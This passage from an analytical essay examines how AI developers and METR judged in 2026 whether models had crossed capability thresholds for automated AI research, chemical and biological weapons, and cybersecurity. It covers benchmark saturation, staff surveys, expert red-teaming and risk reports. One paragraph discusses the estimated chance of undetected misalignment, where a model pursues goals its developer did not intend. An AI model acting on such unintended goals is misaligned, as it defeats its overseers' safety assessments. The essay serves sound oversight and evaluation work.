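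Models then became too capable for the new suite as well. Cotra doubted that METR could make enough similar tasks to measure true horizons through the end of 2026. METR did add much longer tasks in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, which is small compared with the possible systematic errors in those times.

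The November update by Kinniment and colleagues also includes a newer index, the MCI, and an appendix on how METR models it, but no index can make up for a lack of tasks that strong models fail.

### Comparing correct answers

A test may still yield information after every model solves it, because one model may solve a problem more skilfully than another. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, AISI and several European institutes, examines whether a judge can see the difference. The researchers used transcripts, the full records of models' reasoning, messages and use of tools, and simulated saturation with past models:

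1. They grouped models by the half-year of their release, and used each group to make predictions about the next.
2. They called an item saturated if the three best models in the earlier group had all solved it.
3. They gave a language model two correct transcripts for the same saturated item and asked which came from the more capable model. They showed each pair in both orders.
4. They used comparisons among the earlier models, whose abilities they knew, to turn the judge's preferences into ability estimates for the newer ones.
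5. They checked those estimates against the newer models' results on the unsaturated items, which the judge never saw.

The table shows the average squared error for 16 newer models. The baseline assigns every newer model the earlier group's average ability, since all the models score the same on saturated items.

| Field | Baseline | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
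| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Judging cut the squared error by a factor of 5.3 overall, which means the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5 units of ability. The improvement was significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics on the researchers' main statistical test, which also accounts for the uncertainty of each prediction. They also tried different definitions of saturation and describe their results as robust to the choice.

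The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. In coding, the abilities listed in the paper suggest that most of the baseline's squared error comes from ignoring the average improvement over half a year. A tester who extended the past trend would remove much of that error without reading any transcripts. Judging would still help distinguish models released at about the same time and spot a model that departs from the trend.

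The method failed on the largest departure in the data, which came in early 2025 when developers released the first open reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics, the method underestimated five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units, and its average squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly halved the error. Underestimates like these could lead a developer to clear a dangerous model, and they occurred just after a new kind of model had made a large jump, when a developer most needs a warning.

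Judging is also less accurate when the model's reasoning is hidden, which raised the squared error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. A developer can read its own models' reasoning, but outside testers often can't. Even without the reasoning, the method beat the baseline in coding on all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The method seems worth trying as a cheap extra check on a saturated test, but not as the basis for clearing a model.

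### General capability and dangerous ability

Even a perfect measure of a model's general capability wouldn't show whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. Models with similar general scores can differ widely in a specific ability. In Anthropic's results, the AECI puts Mythos 5.1 only 1.25 points above Opus 5, well within both intervals. But in cybersecurity, which has its own safety threshold, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the tests in its system card. It scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on CoBench, which measures skill at diagnosing problems in AI research.

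Adding benchmarks to a general index can't remove the error that arises when a model's ability in one field differs from its general level. Suppose the index has a standard error of 2 points, and models' abilities in biology typically differ from their general level by 5 points. The index then measures biology ability with a standard error of √(2² + 5²), or 5.4 points. With unlimited benchmarks, the error would still be 5 points. A biology test with a standard error of 4 points would be a better measure, even though its standard error is twice that of the index. Combining the two, with nearly two thirds of the weight on the biology test, would reduce the error to 3.2 points.

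So the index is still informative if the developer knows how closely the two abilities are correlated. The developer can estimate this from earlier models' scores on both kinds of test, though a new training method could change the relationship. The index is most useful as a starting assumption to update with the results of a specific test, or as a reason to investigate further when the index and the specific test disagree.

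An index built only from tests of the relevant ability avoids much of the problem. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, rescaled so they can be compared with the general one. A model might have a general ECI of 155 but do as well in mathematics as a typical model at 160. However, these indices use fewer benchmarks. Epoch requires only two on which the model scores between 5% and 95%, and results on two tests are weak evidence of how the model would do on a third.

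Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. Epoch, by contrast, treats a ten-point gain as equally impressive anywhere on the ECI. Lewis's objection matters more for setting a safety margin from past gains, or for judging whether progress has sped up, than for a trigger decision, which only requires knowing whether a model is above or below the threshold. METR judged whether progress had sped up when it estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration from Anthropic's index, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

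The choice of benchmarks also gives easily tested abilities more weight in general indices. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Epoch cautions that other abilities may not have improved as fast. A model could therefore be further from a threshold that depends on research judgement than its score on a general index suggests.

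A general index can also make a model look safer than it is. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. A developer that ran its biology tests only on models with a high general score could miss a model trained specifically for virology.

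## What developers decided when their tests could not settle the matter

A developer with an unclear test result still has to decide which safeguards to use. When Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem in 2026, they relied on staff opinion, expert red-teaming, a trend line or a precautionary assumption, depending on the danger.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16

In February, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating AI research. Most of the relevant tests had saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month concluded that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields and was not very close to doing so.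 It rated the risk of a catastrophe from such automation as very low.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. A developer who considers missing a threshold crossing 20 times as bad as applying unnecessary safeguards should act once the chance passes about 5%. Even 16 answers of "Unlikely" could not have shown whether staff put the chance above or below 5%.

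Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with the five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had lowered their assessment of the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, so METR objected to Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it read only summaries of the conversations.

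Following up only on the alarming answers can bias a survey even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose six of the 16 people misread the question, and three gave alarming answers by mistake while three gave reassuring ones. The follow-up corrects the three alarming mistakes and leaves the three reassuring ones in place.

The sample was also small. If the 16 were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, five dissenters would be consistent with 14% to 56% of all the researchers dissenting. Colleagues share information and blind spots, so their errors can be correlated. If that correlation were 0.5, 16 opinions would carry about as much information as two independent ones.

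METR nevertheless rated the sample size as a minor issue and the answer options as a significant one, which seems right. If the 16 staff had given percentages averaging 10%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, the average would have had a standard error of only 3 points, small enough to distinguish a staff view of 10% from one of 50%. The staff could still have been wrong, and METR doubts, based on its randomised trials with software developers, that people accurately judge how AI affects their own work.

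METR also thought Anthropic had asked about too narrow a danger. Research progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

In a review published in May, METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. The review supports Anthropic's conclusion but not the way Anthropic reached it, because the months of public use came after the decision.

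METR recommended that future surveys include more participants, use neutral wording, and offer either a "<1% chance" option or a blank where respondents can enter any percentage. The original survey had introduced its key question as being about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and two thresholds for weapons

In September, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had done so. The model's virology scores were high, though one exceeded the test's cutoff by only 0.01. Anthropic was already treating several earlier models the same way, so the decision required no new kind of safeguard.

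Anthropic judged that the same model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for new kinds of weapons. It based this judgement mostly on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts tried to use the model for such work. The model lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas, and its confidence in its technical guidance did not reliably indicate whether the guidance was right.

Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these exercises, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If three randomly chosen experts all find a model inadequate, up to 63% of similar experts could still disagree, by the calculation used earlier for a model that fails every trial. That calculation understates the evidence somewhat, because experts also give reasons that other people can check. But nobody can tell from three experts' reasons what a fourth, with different skills, might have got out of the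 model.

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but they thought such a shallow evaluation would not be good enough for more powerful models. They also noted that Anthropic had apparently added no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

They also suspected that one existing test, the RNA design task, had not drawn out the model's full ability. The human participants had two to three hours, which would cost $300 to $750 at the reviewers' estimate of $150 to $250 an hour for such specialists, but the model had a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at the public price of Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1's better results on Anthropic's longer version of the task partly support this objection.

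The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities. Anthropic had arranged one for AI research by METR (2026), which had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. A decision that depends on the impressions of a few experts needs outside assessment at least as much as the decision about AI research did.

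### Has AI doubled the pace of AI progress?

Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research is about the company's rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions under the policy of July 2026:

1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
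2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of its indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

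Anthropic's public statement may have been its best guess, but a best guess just below a threshold doesn't rule out a true value above it. If METR's figure of 1.97 had a standard error of even 5%, the chance that the true value exceeded two would be about 38%.

METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Their main measurement compares growth in Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 with growth before that date. The published estimates of the acceleration, which come from METR except for the 1.7, vary a good deal:

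| Estimated acceleration | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | the index with all developers' models included |
| about 1.7 | an earlier estimate, without the newest internal models |
| 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | METR's main estimate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | METR's estimates under other choices of method |
| about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR | METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks |

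The 1.4 comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the 1.7 from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz attributes the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 to adding unreleased models, so an outsider who saw only public models would have had weaker evidence of an acceleration.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 does not settle whether the threshold was crossed. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the standard error is about 16%. At the usual 5% level, only an estimate below about 1.5 would rule out a doubling, and only one above about 2.6 would establish it. If all values were equally plausible beforehand, an estimate of 1.9 leaves a little under a 40% chance that the true figure exceeds two. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 adds uncertainty, because some choices of method yield hardly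 any acceleration.

Waiting for more data would take too long. If models arrive at a steady rate, the standard error of a trend's slope is inversely proportional to the length of the record raised to the power 1.5. A second year of results would therefore cut the error in the recent slope by almost two thirds. But if the pace of progress really had doubled, Anthropic's models would advance as much during that year as they previously did in two.

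#### What caused the acceleration

The second condition is even harder to test. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, according to EconoTimes. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though other factors unrelated to AI had probably contributed to the gains in late 2025.

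If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. On a strict reading of the threshold, AI must cause a doubling by itself, so total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast. Cotra's summary suggests a looser reading, in which it is enough that progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, suggests another possible cause of Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025, so its acceleration may be the same effect arriving later. This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, because the industry as a whole had already sped up. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two other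 explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Future results should help distinguish these explanations. After a one-off change in training methods, progress would continue at a new, steady rate. If AI is speeding up AI research, progress should keep accelerating, unless new ideas become harder to find at the same time.

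Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She also argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity:

1. Capabilities grow through more computing power and through better methods. If the two had contributed equally and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double.
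2. Better methods require experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments does not speed up, labour must become nine times as productive to triple the rate, because 3² = 9.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes still more.

Allowing for uncertainty in the first two steps, Cotra puts the initial increase at four to nine times and the current one at perhaps ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated about 12 times, which seems consistent with Cotra's estimates. But METR gave those polls little weight because respondents had not thought about their answers for long. METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks independently.

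#### What outsiders could see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Cotra reports that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking AI is behind the continuing acceleration, and Mowshowitz notes that they also cover the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check the 80% figure, on which the second condition depends.

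The terms were at least better than in the spring, when Anthropic had the power to veto METR's whole review but did not use it. This time METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose which findings depended on redacted evidence. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but thought Congress should seek the full report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment on 5 November, looks back at the August decision. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the early-warning threshold.

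#### Anthropic's decision

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it wrote in an amended share prospectus that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

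Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. The system card assessed only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus also took account of the progress Anthropic expects from later models. METR had also judged in September that Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic thus declared the threshold met without having a model that could do so. METR had raised this possibility in its spring review, warning that ruling out full automation was not enough.

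Counting expected progress lets Anthropic act before the trend data can confirm a doubling. That seems sensible for an early warning, but outsiders can't check a forecast about models they can't see. Anthropic could publish its forecasts with dates and numbers so others could at least check them afterwards.

### OpenAI's two cybersecurity ratings

OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule this out. An outsider therefore can't infer from the rating how capable the model was. Anthropic took the same precautionary approach to CB-1.

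The "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra in September was a positive finding that the model had reached the threshold, and AISI's Zero Energy results supported it in December. Those results came from a single network, but even a coarse test can show that a model has reached a threshold if the test is close enough to the danger itself.

AISI could repeat a few runs on a corrected network to find out how much the misconfiguration affected the results. OpenAI did not need to wait for those runs, because by September it was already treating the model as Critical.

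### Comparing the responses

| Decision | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, automated research | survey of 16 staff | below the threshold |
| Mythos 5.1, known weapons | high scores, crossing not excluded | treated as past it |
| Mythos 5.1, new weapons | red-teaming by a few experts | below the threshold |
| Anthropic, doubled progress | trend and forecasts | August: not yet; November: met |
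| GPT-5.3-Codex, High | crossing not excluded | treated as past it |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical | attack capability | past the threshold |

#### Assuming that the model has crossed

This is the easiest response to defend when the safeguards already exist. The developer doesn't need a precise test, and a mistake leads to unnecessary restrictions instead of a dangerous model without safeguards. For known biological weapons, that seems a good trade.

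The assumption also has drawbacks. It restricts harmless work and removes much of the reason to measure the ability accurately, although the developer will still need good measurements to judge the next threshold up. After Anthropic assumed that Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1, it still had to decide whether the model had also crossed CB-2, with much thinner evidence.

The assumption also doesn't protect anyone if the safeguards fail. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's document. The disclosure led to a worse assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

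The appropriate safeguard is less clear for automated research. A classifier can block an outside user's request for help with a pathogen, but Anthropic wants its own staff to use its models for research. Assuming that a model has crossed the automated research threshold is useful only if the company has decided what it will then do differently, such as slowing some training or allowing outside monitoring.

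#### Relying on expert judgement

Experts can notice weaknesses that a test score doesn't show, such as a model's inability to tell which of the plausible experiments it proposes are worth doing. They can also work quickly, and there may be no adequate substitute for them for CB-2.

Nobody knows how large the errors in employees' judgments are. Anyone can calculate the standard error of a 100-item test, but 16 employees may share the same mistake and have an interest in the release. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping a record of its experts' forecasts. Suppose 16 people each make 20 predictions about a new model's test results, and give each event a 10% chance. If 90 of the 320 events happen, the developer should treat their next "10%" as closer to 28%. Such a record takes several releases to build, so developers should start it before the tests saturate.

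Outside experts are less likely to share the company's interests, though they often depend on it for access. An outside review is more useful before a release than after. METR began its official review of the Opus 4.6 decision in March, too late for its criticism to change that decision, though it could influence later ones.

#### Replacing thresholds with an overall assessment

Anthropic's 2026 policy partly moves away from yes-or-no thresholds by requiring regular reports on overall risk, which consider safeguards and the models' behaviour as well as their abilities. A small error in one test score is therefore less likely to change the outcome. A model with a dangerous ability may pose little risk if few people can use it and the company monitors them well, so it can help to judge risk separately from ability. In its November review, METR found that the risk was low even though Anthropic's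 models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

But an overall rating can be vaguer than a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its case about misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developer did not intend, on a series of claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not detected is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If these phrases mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 70% chance of preventing the harm, the chance of catastrophe is 0.3%. If they mean 10% and 55%, it is 4.5%, 15 times as high. Anthropic raised its overall rating for this danger from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Without numbers, a reader can't tell how large that increase was.

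An overall assessment still requires measuring capabilities. Anthropic's February case for very low risk from automated research depended on the claim that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, which rested on the survey. The company added that if it became less confident of this, it would need to make its risk reports more comprehensive. More comprehensive reports would not necessarily have meant stronger safeguards.

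These assessments also take a long time to check. The August report is 186 pages long and covers February to July, and METR published its review of one section in November. The thresholds can change in the meantime. Anthropic lists three new versions of its policy that took effect between 29 April and 8 July, and the August report describes updated thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons. The changes may be improvements, but they make the February and August decisions harder to compare because the thresholds were different.

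The best approach is probably to use both a fixed threshold and an overall assessment. A developer can set the threshold in advance and bind itself to add safeguards or pause when it can't rule out that its model has crossed it. It can then use the overall assessment to decide whether those measures are enough. If the assessment replaces the threshold altogether, the developer can respond to each worrying result by adjusting its argument, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the adjustment was reasonable.

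### A checklist for reading a trigger decision

1. Find the exact threshold and the version of the policy it comes from. Check whether the wording has changed since the last decision.
2. Look for the result that would have changed the decision, and for evidence that the company chose it before testing.
3. Separate "we ruled this out" from "we did not find this" and "our best guess is below the line".
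4. Count the independent items, people or networks behind the result. Leave out repeated attempts, and calculate an interval if the company gives none.
5. Ask whether anyone checked the answer keys, and how close the score is to the attainable maximum.
6. If experts decided, find out who chose them, which answers they could give and whether anyone questioned only the alarming answers.
7. Check which models the decision covers, including unreleased ones, and how much time and computing power the testers gave them.
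8. See what outside reviewers could read, whether they reported before the release and what the company could remove from their report.
9. Identify what the company would have done differently if it had reached the opposite conclusion.
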